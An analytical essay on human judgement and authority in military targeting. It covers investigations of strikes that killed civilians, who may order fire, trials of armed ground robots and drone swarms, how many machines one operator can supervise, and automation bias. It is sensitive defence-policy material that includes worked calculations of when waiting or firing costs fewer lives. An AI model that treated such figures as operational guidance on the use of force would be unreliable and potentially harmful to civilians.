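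Said also found that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. He said the child was easy to miss in real time. His recommendations included having someone challenge the strike team's assessment, sharing information better and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike.

Steven Kwon, who ran the aid organisation, called the investigation deeply disappointing and inadequate. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone, which drew further protests. Much of the evidence stayed classified, so outsiders could not test whether the child really was so hard to see. If the finding is right and everyone acted reasonably on what they believed, the process allowed a series of reasonable-looking judgements to end in a family's death, and individual honesty would not prevent it from happening again.

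### What might have changed the outcomes

Better or additional cameras would probably have made the least difference. At Uruzgan, a supervisor in Florida doubled the number of people watching, but this did not widen the camera's narrow field of view, and the original screeners could already see children. In Kabul, several drones watched one car. At Shejaiya, soldiers had a note, cries, signs and a white flag as evidence. A direct link from the aerial camera to the marksman might have helped there, but only if someone was watching and the marksman's orders allowed him to hold fire.

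A better label might have helped most at Uruzgan. The ground commander could not see the drone's video, so what he knew depended on how the reports were worded. A report of "two children, one possible rifle, nobody firing" would have given him a reason to ask more questions. At Shejaiya, "possible hostages or trap" would have been a better marking than "booby-trapped", if the next battalion had received it. In Kabul, "white Corolla, contents unknown" might have been a better description of the car, but the people watching would still have had to resist inferring its contents from the intelligence.

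More time helps if someone uses it to look for evidence against the attack. McHale praised the ground commander at Uruzgan for waiting several hours, yet the commander's second-in-command recalled that the impression of a threat "kept on building, and building, and building". That impression also grew during the eight hours in Kabul. At Shejaiya, much shorter delays might have saved all three men. According to Ynetnews, Halevi said the soldiers should have waited another second and shouted a question in Hebrew. Haim might have survived if the commander had waited until everyone had heard the order to hold fire.

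Different rules could have forced those checks. At Shejaiya, a rule could have required soldiers to challenge anyone who was unarmed and not attacking. At Uruzgan, rules could have required any report of a child to reach the ground commander in the screener's own words, and a headquarters to consult a lawyer before he attacked. The Kabul team could have assigned someone to look only for civilians during the last few minutes before launch.

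There is some evidence that tighter rules reduce civilian casualties. In July 2009, McChrystal tightened the restrictions on airstrikes in Afghanistan. Gregory cites research by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, who found that civilian casualties attributed to the US and its allies were 28 per cent lower in the following year than in the period before, and that airstrike deaths fell by more than 33 per cent. Other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall. The directive was already in force when the helicopters attacked at Uruzgan, but it allowed commanders to strike in self-defence. The ground commander judged the convoy an imminent threat, although it had been six or seven kilometres from his nearest troops when the passengers stopped to pray.

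All these rules carry risks. Hagari said that gunmen in Shejaiya, wearing civilian clothes and carrying no weapons, had tried to lure soldiers towards bombs. A soldier who always waits will sometimes give a real attacker time to act. If the Corolla had held a bomb, a delay in Kabul might have killed people at the airport. The case for a check is strongest when waiting adds little risk, as when Haim was calling for help and soldiers had his building covered.

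### How often such errors occur

These three cases cannot show how often surveillance leads to wrongful deaths, because they are among the few mistakes that were discovered and publicly investigated. At Shejaiya, soldiers checked who the dead men were after noticing that one of them looked Western. PBS noted at the time that Palestinians had several times reported Israeli soldiers opening fire on civilians. If the three men had been Palestinian civilians, the army might never have searched for the dog's camera or compared the footage with the marksman's account.

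Most incidents that armies review do not become public. In August 2026, the Israeli military said it had completed reviews of 150 incidents involving its troops in Gaza. According to Siasat's *Israel launches probes into killings of Hind Rajab, paramedics*, it announced decisions on five and opened criminal investigations into two. An incident has to attract attention before anyone reviews it, so the 150 are not a random sample of shootings.

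The three cases also leave out every occasion when a drone operator saw a child and an officer called off an attack. If surveillance contributed to ten wrongful attacks in a year and prevented fifty, a collection of inquiries would include some of the ten and none of the fifty. The collection might look much the same if surveillance contributed to fifty and prevented ten.

Gregory cites a study by Larry Lewis of military records from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, which found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. Drones released 278 of the 5,102 weapons that coalition aircraft used there in 2010. The study is better evidence of how often drone strikes harm civilians than any single disaster, but it counts only strikes by armed drones, so it would not count Uruzgan as a drone strike, because helicopters fired the weapons.

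## Who may order fire, and what changes when the robot is armed

The Predator crew at Uruzgan watched the convoy for hours, but the decision to attack belonged to the ground commander, who could not see the video. He held engagement authority, the power of a named role to order or permit force. Armies give this authority to different people depending on how a target arises, and the person who holds it often does not have the best view of the target.

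### Planned attacks, targets found on the day and self-defence

US joint doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets chosen in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that a force finds too late to plan for in the usual way. Self-defence has its own rules, because a soldier under fire cannot wait for a headquarters. On the invented block, authority might work like this:

| Situation | Who decides | What that person can see | How an order to stop reaches the weapon |
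|---|---|---|---|
| Planned attack on a shop thought to hold weapons | A senior commander, with advice from intelligence staff and a lawyer | Photographs, reports and an estimate of civilian harm, some of them hours old | From headquarters to the aircraft or gun crew |
| Mortar fire on two men found on the roof | An officer at battalion, at the company commander's request | A label, a symbol on a map and, if he asks for it, live video | By radio to the mortar crew |
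| Return fire at a man shooting from a window | The soldier under fire or his squad leader | The window itself, for a second or two | A shout or a hand signal |

The commander of a planned attack has the most time to decide. US forces often require senior officers to approve attacks that are likely to harm civilians, and those officers can ask for another photograph or a smaller weapon. But the facts can change after approval. If a family takes shelter in the targeted shop overnight, someone has to notice them, know that an attack is coming and contact headquarters before the crew releases the weapon.

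In the case of the men on the roof, more people can stop the attack than can start it. In US artillery practice, anyone who sees a danger can call "check firing", which tells the crew to stop firing at once. A drone operator who notices the washing line can therefore prevent the next round without engagement authority, as long as he has a radio link to the crew. He can't stop a round already in the air, and its flight may last half a minute.

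The US Standing Rules of Engagement, whose unclassified part dates from 2005, give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which includes the threat of imminent force. A soldier under fire can see the danger for himself and normally needs no permission to fire back, although his commander can restrict this. Stopping him may be harder than stopping the mortars, because he may not hear a shouted order, as apparently happened at Shejaiya.

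A target can move from one row of the table to another, which changes the checks required. Under the Standing Rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, which leaves room for judgements like the ground commander's about the distant convoy at Uruzgan. If the company commander on the invented block reports that the men on the roof are about to shoot, he may be able to order an attack that would otherwise need battalion's approval. He may be right about the men, but nobody else will look at the video before the attack.

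### How early decisions narrow the last one

Other people have usually made several important decisions before an officer approves fire. Suppose the brigade commander sets the boundaries of the operation the night before and writes the rules for using force within them. The next day, a drone operator accepts the identification of a target. Staff choose a weapon and, as part of that choice, should check who is near the target. The officer at battalion then approves or refuses fire. Until the round lands, someone may still be able to stop it or prevent the next one.

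Suppose sixteen misidentified residents come up as possible targets during a week. The operator, the staff and the approving officer each catch half of the mistakes that reach them, so eight remain after the first check, four after the second and two after the third. Now suppose the brigade's rules declare that everyone still on the block is hostile. All sixteen meet that rule, so the operator and the staff have no reason to object. If the officer still catches half, eight residents come under attack instead of two. To get back to two, he would have to catch fourteen by himself, in the same thirty seconds and from the same picture.

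These numbers are invented, and real checks are rarely independent, but the disputed orders at Shejaiya may have left the marksman in a similar position.

A narrow final decision can be reasonable when the earlier decisions were careful and recent. An officer who approves fire on a bunker does not need to repeat a week of intelligence work, but he does need to know who made the earlier decisions, when and on what evidence, and to have the power to reopen them.

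### Fort Knox, October 2026

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested this division of labour with four driverless vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026) report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that US European Command had asked for the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces.

The test began with a simulated tip from satellite imagery, and an operator sent the vehicles to the area. One climbed a hill while the others waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 m away. Three of the four vehicles carried a drone that could observe or attack.

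Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, told reporters that the robots' movement and detection were autonomous in the Pentagon's test. "But they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*).

How much the operator can judge depends on what reaches the screen. According to Okdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the Army's own article, he receives each detection as a cropped image of what the robot saw. Software therefore chooses which part of the scene to send, although Gregory said the operator had total control over what to do about the detection. On the invented block, a crop that ends a metre either side of the man would leave out a washing line or a child three metres away. The crop is a convenient way to direct the operator's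 attention if he can also open the whole frame and replay the previous minute. Otherwise, he is approving an attack on a place he has hardly seen.

The press accounts call the person who approves fire an operator and give no rank or role. The operator may hold engagement authority or may press the button for a commander who has already agreed. Published accounts of the South Korean exercise held the day before named the battalion commander as the person who decided. After a mistake, an investigator needs to know whose judgement the approval was meant to reflect.

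Fort Knox was also an easy place to identify a target. The range is open, hilly country chosen to resemble parts of Europe, and an Army photograph shows a damaged mock enemy vehicle. DARPA plans another test in December with serving soldiers. That test could at least show whether someone who did not help build the system ever rejects one of its detections.

### The Wingman trials

*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) gives a much more detailed account of troops firing a robot's weapon. It includes feedback from two crews, one of soldiers and one of Marines, after a week of gunnery at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Each crew sat in one Humvee and controlled a second, uncrewed Humvee with a remotely operated weapon. They were the first soldiers and Marines to use the system, and they used it on a gunnery range, not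 in a town.

The vehicle commander authorised each engagement, and a gunner beside him pulled the trigger. Both identified targets from video, so two people had to agree, but if both were looking at the robot's feed, a blurred picture could mislead them in the same way. Another crew member could provide a separate view through a long-range sight on the crewed vehicle, if the target was visible from there.

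The crews often could not see well. The robot's weapon sight had no daylight camera, and a thermal picture does not show colour, so a gunner using one could miss that a cloth on a stick was white. Gunners asked for a second camera with a wide view because the weapon sight showed little outside the target area. The gunner's video froze or became choppy in several runs, and once it went completely blurry at full zoom. A soldier leaning round a door frame also has a narrow view, but he can turn his head and hear someone crying in the next room.

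The commander also had to go through several menus to mark a target as friendly or hostile. The crews asked for the operator of the long-range sight to do this instead, which would save time, and that operator might have a better view. But the commander would then receive targets already marked "hostile" and might stop identifying them himself.

The most serious problems involved stopping. After an emergency stop during one live-fire run, the Army crew had trouble regaining control of the weapon. In another run, the Marines' weapon kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Schaefer and colleagues do not report the cause, how long the firing lasted or how the crew ended it. The Army crew's weapon once fired at too high an angle, and the engagement had to stop. An Army safety memo forbade moving the robot with live ammunition loaded, so the crews put chocks under its wheels.

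Crews normally disarmed the weapon between targets, a safe habit that the engineers had not planned for. If the gunner disarmed the weapon and then pressed the switch on his control handle, the software tilted the weapon upwards, as designed. Switching back made the picture jump, and he had to find the target again. The arming switch was also badly placed, so he had to use a second hand or let go of the joystick. A crew under pressure might start leaving the weapon armed to avoid these problems. The engineers later disabled the tilting function on the vehicle.

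Radio contact with the robot failed in at least two practice runs without ammunition. The software could store instructions for what the robot should do after losing contact, but the Wingman project was not yet using them. The commander's screen showed that communications were down but not how to restore them. When a crew must hold the link open to fire, losing the link prevents new shots, which protects bystanders. That protection is weaker if the weapon is already firing and the order to stop must travel over the same link.

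Across the eight runs without ammunition, the crews met the qualifying standard in 44 of 56 engagements. With live ammunition, they met it in 11 of 28 engagements and did not fire in six. The gap exaggerates the effect of real ammunition, because in the runs without it the vehicle commander judged whether the target was down, and no bullet had to hit it. The scores measure performance, speed and communication within the crew, and Schaefer and colleagues give no separate score for correctly deciding not to fire.

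The Wingman failures show why a human with authority to stop a weapon also needs a tested means of doing it. Some of the crew commanding the weapon said its unreliability made them feel unsafe. The failures are not a fair description of current armed robots, because engineers have had eight years to fix the frozen screens and badly placed switches.

### The argument for restraint

A robot that goes through a door first, armed or not, gives its operator more time to look. If a man inside is holding a long object, a soldier who waits to identify it may be killed, while an operator who waits at first risks only the robot.

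A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a soldier who waits has a 50 per cent chance of being killed if the man is a fighter, and a soldier who fires at once kills the man whoever he is. Counting only the lives of soldiers and civilians, waiting is better until the chance that the man is a fighter reaches about 67 per cent. If a robot is in the doorway instead, and a fighter who gets away has a 10 per cent chance of killing a soldier later, waiting is better until that chance reaches about 91 per cent. If the only evidence is a detector's flag that is right 82 per cent of the time, the soldier in this example would fire and the robot's operator would wait. Soldiers do not decide by such a formula, and the law does not require them to.

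The operator will wait only if his rules let him treat the robot as expendable. Under the US rules, a hostile act includes an attack on property that commanders have designated for protection. If a force designates its robots, a shot or perhaps a thrown stone could entitle the operator to fire back even though nobody is in danger. A force that wanted operators to hold their fire could order them not to shoot just to save a machine. But if robots were scarce and one was lost this way, the next squad would have to go in without one.

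Restraint also depends on how close the soldiers are to the robot. If a squad is waiting in the stairwell behind it, a fighter can still throw a grenade past it at them. This gives the operator a reason to hurry, despite having a worse view than the squad leader would have had in the robot's place.

### The argument that force becomes easier

A commander who considers a building too dangerous for soldiers may still order an attack if he has robots. Suppose he would have sent soldiers into 10 doubtful buildings, with a 4 per cent chance of a wrongful shooting in each. With armed robots he enters 50, and the operators' patience cuts the chance to 1 per cent. The expected number of wrongful shootings still rises, from 0.4 to 0.5. Operators can therefore show more restraint while the commander becomes readier to fight, and testing only individual entries will miss the increase in wrongful shootings.

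During the 101st Airborne Division's exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, a commander used robots to strike first. One company attacked a trench protected by wire and mines, a task in which infantry normally suffer many casualties. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, said in Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) that he wanted the riflemen to arrive at a trench where "everybody's dead, there's nobody left defending".

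*3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) contains the transcript of Bell's call with reporters. Bell said the company commander used 35 drones to attack jammers, bunkers and fighting positions and to lay smoke, before two ground robots brought up explosive charges to clear the wire and mines. Every target had been struck before the riflemen arrived. The defenders were simulated, so nobody could try to surrender.

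This is an understandable way to save soldiers' lives when attacking an enemy army's trench in open country. But Bell used the robots' expendability to attack earlier rather than to observe for longer. The same plan would be dangerous in an apartment house, where the "fighting positions" are windows and some belong to residents. The riflemen might have recognised a family at the door, but they would arrive after every window had been hit.

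Bell credited the company commander with the plan, and Breaking Defense reports that each drone had its own operator. In describing the breach, Bell did not say whether an operator could choose a new target or needed permission. He may have thought it too obvious to mention, since the positions were known in advance. In a town, though, operators would keep finding people the plan had not covered.

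His brigade also used drones that could fly themselves to impact once the operator had selected a person or object and the drone had locked on. Bell wanted this because drones that flew behind a line of trees lost contact with their operators. It should also make attacks more accurate, and easier for a tired nineteen-year-old operator. But if the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack, and the last human judgement comes at lock-on. A resident can walk 14 m in the next ten seconds of flight, far enough to come out of a doorway and reach the target. Bell did not say whether the drones in the breach had this function.

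The brigade used the Hunter WOLF, a ground robot armed with a machine gun, mainly to guard a battery of howitzers, covering ground where the battalion had no soldiers to spare. A human sentry can fire in self-defense, but a robot sentry's operator may be in no danger, so rules written for a sentry's own safety do not settle when the operator may fire. Someone approaching the guns in an exercise area is probably from the opposing force, but in a city it could be a person walking home.

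Operators may move farther from the scene. According to Oliverio, the US Army chose four companies in July 2026 to build prototypes that could breach obstacles under fire while out of their controllers' sight. The Army plans an assessment in early 2027.

### China's urban exercise

Fort Benning, Fort Knox and the trench at Fort Polk were all outside towns. China's army held an exercise in a mock city. The state broadcaster CGTN reported it briefly in *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026), and the Cypriot news site Sigmalive carries a longer account from the Greek broadcaster ERT, which describes multi-storey buildings, narrow alleys, barbed wire and concrete barriers.

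Attack drones and ground robots loaded with explosives went in first. A tracked robot with a machine gun, a rocket launcher and an anti-tank missile supported the infantry. Farther into the city, four-legged robots called "wolves" moved round the sides and laid down suppressive fire. A soldier in the unit, Liang Jiaying, said that breaking through the outer defences had always been the hardest phase, with the heaviest losses, and that cheap uncrewed systems now greatly reduced them.

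Suppressive fire is meant to stop an enemy from shooting or moving, and soldiers often direct it at a window without seeing anyone there. Approval then rests on an earlier judgement that the window is an enemy position and that nobody else is behind it, rather than on having identified a person. Soldiers provide this fire partly because their comrades are exposed in the street. If only robots are in the street, that reason is weaker, and a commander could ask for better evidence about the window first. Neither account suggests that the Chinese commanders did so, and neither mentions civilians or people playing them.

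Both accounts also omit who authorised the robots to fire. A month earlier, CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026) had described the robots as sharing information in real time and carrying out precise strikes. That description would fit a soldier firing by remote control, a soldier approving targets picked by software, or robots firing without approval. State media were advertising a weapon, so the omission is poor evidence for any of these. According to Sigmalive, soldiers who took part said this kind of training was already standard practice, so the Chinese army presumably has written rules on who may give the order to fire.

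### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Breaking Defense notes that reports of robot assaults have multiplied in recent months, and that in a few unusual cases robots have taken Russian positions with no infantry nearby. Soldiers several miles away reportedly controlled them. The article does not name the places or mention any independent verification. The July landing on the Kinburn Spit also rests on reported accounts. None of these reports confirms that an armed robot has fought in an inhabited town.

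In an assault on a trench, the operator can usually assume that anyone who appears is a soldier, and mainly has to notice whether that person is surrendering or wounded. In a stairwell, the operator would also have to determine whether the person is a soldier or a civilian, using the robot's camera from miles away, over a link that may fail once there is a concrete floor in the way.

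## How many machines one person can supervise

In the attack on the trench at Fort Polk, each of the 35 drones had its own operator. A company clearing a street cannot spare that many people, and armies would like one soldier to supervise several machines. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise with acceptable performance.

### Neglect time and interaction time

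Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably on its own. Interaction time is how long a person must then attend to it before it can work alone again. While one machine works alone, the person can attend to others. If neglect time is three times as long as interaction time, he can attend to three other machines before the first one needs him again, which makes four in all:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

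Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early test by Olsen and Wood, in which people gave goals to simulated robots during a search. Adding robots helped until there were about eight, and after that each extra robot contributed less.

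Suppose each of the four machines on the invented block works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The formula gives 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4, so one soldier could supervise all of them.

A later version of the formula adds waiting time to interaction time. Suppose the soldier loses 30 seconds at the start of each interaction because the picture is slow to arrive or he has to work out what the machine was doing. Suppose he must then spend 60 seconds on an identity check, judging whether the person in the picture is a fighter.

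| What each interaction includes | Time | Formula | Whole machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the machine | 30 s | 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Waiting and controlling | 60 s | 90 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2.5 | 2 |
| Waiting, controlling and an identity check | 120 s | 90 ÷ 120 + 1 = 1.75 | 1 |

In the last row, the soldier has time for only one machine, even though the machines move as well as they do in the first. Waiting time counts in full only if he can do nothing else meanwhile, so he loses less if he can deal with the alley sensor while the drone's picture loads. He cannot do other tasks during an identity check, because he has to look at the picture throughout.

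Measured values vary widely. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in an urban search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan its own actions, and 1.66 when it could not. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. A figure from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, even when neither task includes an identity check.

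### Taking the flying away from the soldier

In the 2000s, DARPA tried to free soldiers from having to fly reconnaissance drones. Its programme, first called the Heterogeneous Urban RSTA Team and later the Heterogeneous Aerial Reconnaissance Team, let a soldier ask for surveillance of an area or a road. Software then chose the drones, planned their routes, kept them from colliding and pointed their cameras. The soldier could watch and replay the video on a handheld device.

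This lengthens neglect time, because the drones need no pilot, and shortens each interaction to a request. But the drones also alerted the soldier to activity that the software classed as suspicious. In a concept video, they followed people who had got into a van. Getting into a van can be innocent, so the soldier has to judge what the drones have found.

### Several alerts at once

The soldier with four machines in the first row of the table has no spare time. Four 30-second interactions fill the two-minute cycle, so he can keep up only if the machines need his attention one after another. If each machine needs his attention for a quarter of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. On the block, alerts would probably coincide more often, because a single gunshot can set off both sensors and send people running past the drone and the ground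 robot.

An average can hide such moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that supervising ten of them would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate scales up measurements from a single robot, and the paper warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". It proposes queuing the alerts and pausing only the robot that needs help. A robot in a laboratory can usually pause without harm, but a drone over a city uses up its battery while it hovers, and the man on the roof may leave in the meantime.

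Alerts can also make each interaction slower. The review *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) reports that interruptions and frequent task switching raise a supervisor's workload, and that too little work is also harmful because people lose track of what is happening. Another review, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), cites research suggesting that information from one task can interfere with the next. A soldier who has just looked at an armed man in the alley may be quicker to see a weapon in the drone's picture a few seconds later. The formula uses the same interaction time for every machine, however often the supervisor is interrupted.

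### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested much larger groups of machines at US Army urban training sites. It aimed for a swarm of up to 250 small drones and ground robots working among buildings. Two industrial teams built competing systems. The last exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

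*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports measurements from the team led by the defence company Raytheon BBN. A single "swarm commander" worked in a room where he could not see the vehicles. He wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with an icon for each machine and each thing the machines had found.

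The commander chose from prepared group behaviours instead of steering. Adams compares these behaviours to a quarterback's plays in *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview about the research. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes the play for surveying a building, in which four drones look at the sides and a fifth looks at the roof. The commander could name the building and let software pick the nearest suitable drones. Each drone then planned its own route and flew back when its battery ran low.

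One interaction can therefore cover five drones. If the soldier in the earlier example needed 30 seconds to give such an order and the group then worked for 90 seconds, he could supervise four groups, or twenty drones, with the attention needed for four separate drones. The team also combined many of these behaviours into a mission plan before launch, and the commander could start a large part of it with one action.

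On 16 November, the commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones. By the end of the shift he had deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated, but they were not all moving at once. The other team, from Northrop Grumman, reported a larger demonstration in which, according to Taranta and colleagues, one user controlled 174 machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

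### How hard the commanders worked

To estimate the commander's workload, Adams and colleagues recorded his heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, his speech with a microphone, and the noise in the room with a meter. Software combined these measurements into a score every five seconds, and the researchers counted a score of 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate his workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

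The researchers collected 12,181 usable scores over twelve shifts, and 377 of them, or about half an hour out of 17 hours, were in the overload range. The paper's abstract says that these scores crossed the threshold "frequently", while its introduction puts overload at 3.2 per cent of them. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, usually briefly. The longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

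Overload was also much more common at some times than others. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, overload accounted for 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes. A supervisor who usually has time to spare may still be overloaded when shooting starts.

The worst spell came the next day, when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to give orders to the machines. The number of machines does not explain it, since the team restarted its software during that spell with only 30 vehicles, all simulated. ZME Science's account of the research also attributes many of the overloads to creating new orders or reassigning machines, rather than to the size of the swarm.

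The commanders' remarks support this. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to pick vehicles and had to choose them himself. On one occasion he had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another, he said "we were flying blind" because the positions on his display were at least half a minute old. Adams told Oregon State University that neither commander had felt unable to continue.

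The scores are rough. The team could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so it estimated visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That part of the score could not rise when the commander had too much to look at, although one commander considered vision the largest part of his work. The noise meter also failed for long periods, and the team filled the gaps with plausible values. Stress probably made some scores too high, because it raises a person's heart rate even when they are standing still.

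Even a better workload score would not measure mistakes. A commander who overlooks a report of a civilian may have a lower workload than one who notices it and stops to look. Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but measured their workload, stress and fatigue rather than how many reports they missed or misunderstood.

Only two commanders took part. Both had helped to develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the headset for several hours a week. Their results are good evidence of what a practised expert can do. A corporal with a few weeks' training, who is also in danger of being shot, might manage much less.

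### The other people a swarm needs

A ratio of 174 machines to one person counts only the person at the controls. Over its exercises, the Northrop Grumman team settled on five human roles, each of them about as much as one person could handle without overload:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets objectives, makes and changes the plan, and coordinates the team, but does not control the machines |
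| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into group behaviours, follows the situation and reports intelligence to the commander |
| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and the machines, and fixes faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | Organises launch, recovery, repairs and safety |
| Field support personnel | Recover the machines and prepare them to go out again |

Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures, and some of the safety work was needed only because this was a test. But none of the five descriptions includes judging whether a person the machines have found is a fighter. The commander or the operator could take this on, but each already had a full job.

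The Raytheon team's commander also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries and watched for accidents. One of them told him which plans and behaviours to launch. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their work, because they had to take their attention off the swarm to answer.

On the last day, the team tried two commanders, each responsible for half of its area. One said that this lowered his workload, and his scores never reached overload. The other, whom the sensors did not record, said that his workload rose because the two had to talk more and he had to work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. A second person can help, but the two then have to keep each other informed.

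### When the number of machines changes

The number of machines one person supervises rarely stays constant. Batteries run out, drones crash, and a group that lost contact behind a building may reconnect all at once. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham, studied these changes in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*.

Researchers recruited 34 volunteers online for two studies. Each volunteer watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip, and the volunteer then reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the number of drones from one clip to the next. They compared results from clips that followed a change with results from clips that had the same number of drones but followed no change.

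In the first study, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two. These changes had little effect on accuracy, but workload tended to be the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. Twelve drones could feel like more work to someone who had just watched fourteen than to someone who had just watched ten. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases help people adjust gradually, while some of the effort of watching a larger group persists after the group shrinks.

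In the second study, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. Changes of four affected workload much as changes of two did. With a change of eight, the pattern in workload began to disappear, and people became less accurate after the number jumped and more accurate after it dropped. The researchers think that a large change startles people into starting afresh.

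If this holds outside the laboratory, a supervisor would be most likely to miss something just after a group of drones regains contact. Software could return the drones to his screen a few at a time, but this would hide live pictures from him. The evidence for such a design is thin. The studies were small, and Hunt and colleagues call the effects of small changes modest. They also point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. The volunteers made no decisions about force, and their wrong answers about colours had no harmful consequences.

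Studies differ on whether larger swarms are harder to supervise. *From One to Many* (2024) found that tasks seemed harder with more active robots, especially in longer sessions, while *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* describes group control methods that kept workload steady as swarms grew. The difference may depend on whether the person has to attend to individual machines. A commander can send five drones round a building without thinking about any one of them, but a volunteer who has to notice which drone vanished must track them all.

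### Moving many machines and judging many people

In OFFSET, DARPA put printed square tags, similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes around the mock town to represent civilians, enemies, bombs and pieces of intelligence. When a drone's camera read a tag, software looked up its number in a table and put the matching icon on the commander's display. Commanders therefore did not have to identify anyone themselves, and could not mistake a resident carrying a pipe for an enemy. DARPA used the tags so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarm larger.

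Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes, and that these mistakes, or the need to display the software's confidence, might increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor, the network could carry few of them and vehicles were often out of contact. Inside buildings there was no live video at all. A commander could therefore supervise the whole swarm without looking at any person and deciding who that person was.

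Group control does little to make that decision faster. One order can send five drones to a building, but if they find five people, someone has to judge each one separately. The people may be in different rooms, doing different things, and evidence that one of them is a fighter does not settle whether the others are.

Suppose a commander sends a hundred drones to survey twenty buildings, five to each, and recognition software flags one person in every building. If the flags are as reliable as those of the detector on the crowded block, about fifteen of the twenty people are civilians. One operator who spends 60 seconds checking each person's identity needs twenty minutes to check them all. The last check begins after nineteen minutes, by which time the person being checked could have walked about 1.6 km.

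If a hundred drones find twenty people and the commander spends a minute on each, he needs twenty minutes to judge them all. The pictures will stay current if the drones keep watching the people awaiting his judgement, but soldiers in the street may not be able to wait that long. If he has to finish in two minutes, he has six seconds for each person, and his approval may become a formality. Another hundred drones would double the number of people he has to judge. Even if one person could direct all the drones, the force would need four people looking at pictures to give each of the first twenty a full minute and finish in five minutes.

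## When approval becomes a formality, and how to test for it

A supervisor with six seconds for each person on his screen still formally has the power to refuse. But the US told an international group of experts on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgement, even if he controls every part of the weapon (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

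### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead an officer on the invented block to approve mortar fire on a man because software has wrongly labelled him as armed, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead the officer to assume a flat is empty because no machine has reported anyone there, which they call an error of omission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

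Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three friendly aircrew. The system's automatic identification failed, and the crews' usual practice was to favour the automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

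Time pressure can produce either error. Someone who has no time to check falls back on what he already believes, which may be that the machine is usually right or that the aircraft is hostile. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from a drone might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. Fatigue can probably produce either error too, since approving a proposal and ignoring the tenth alert of the night both take less effort than checking.

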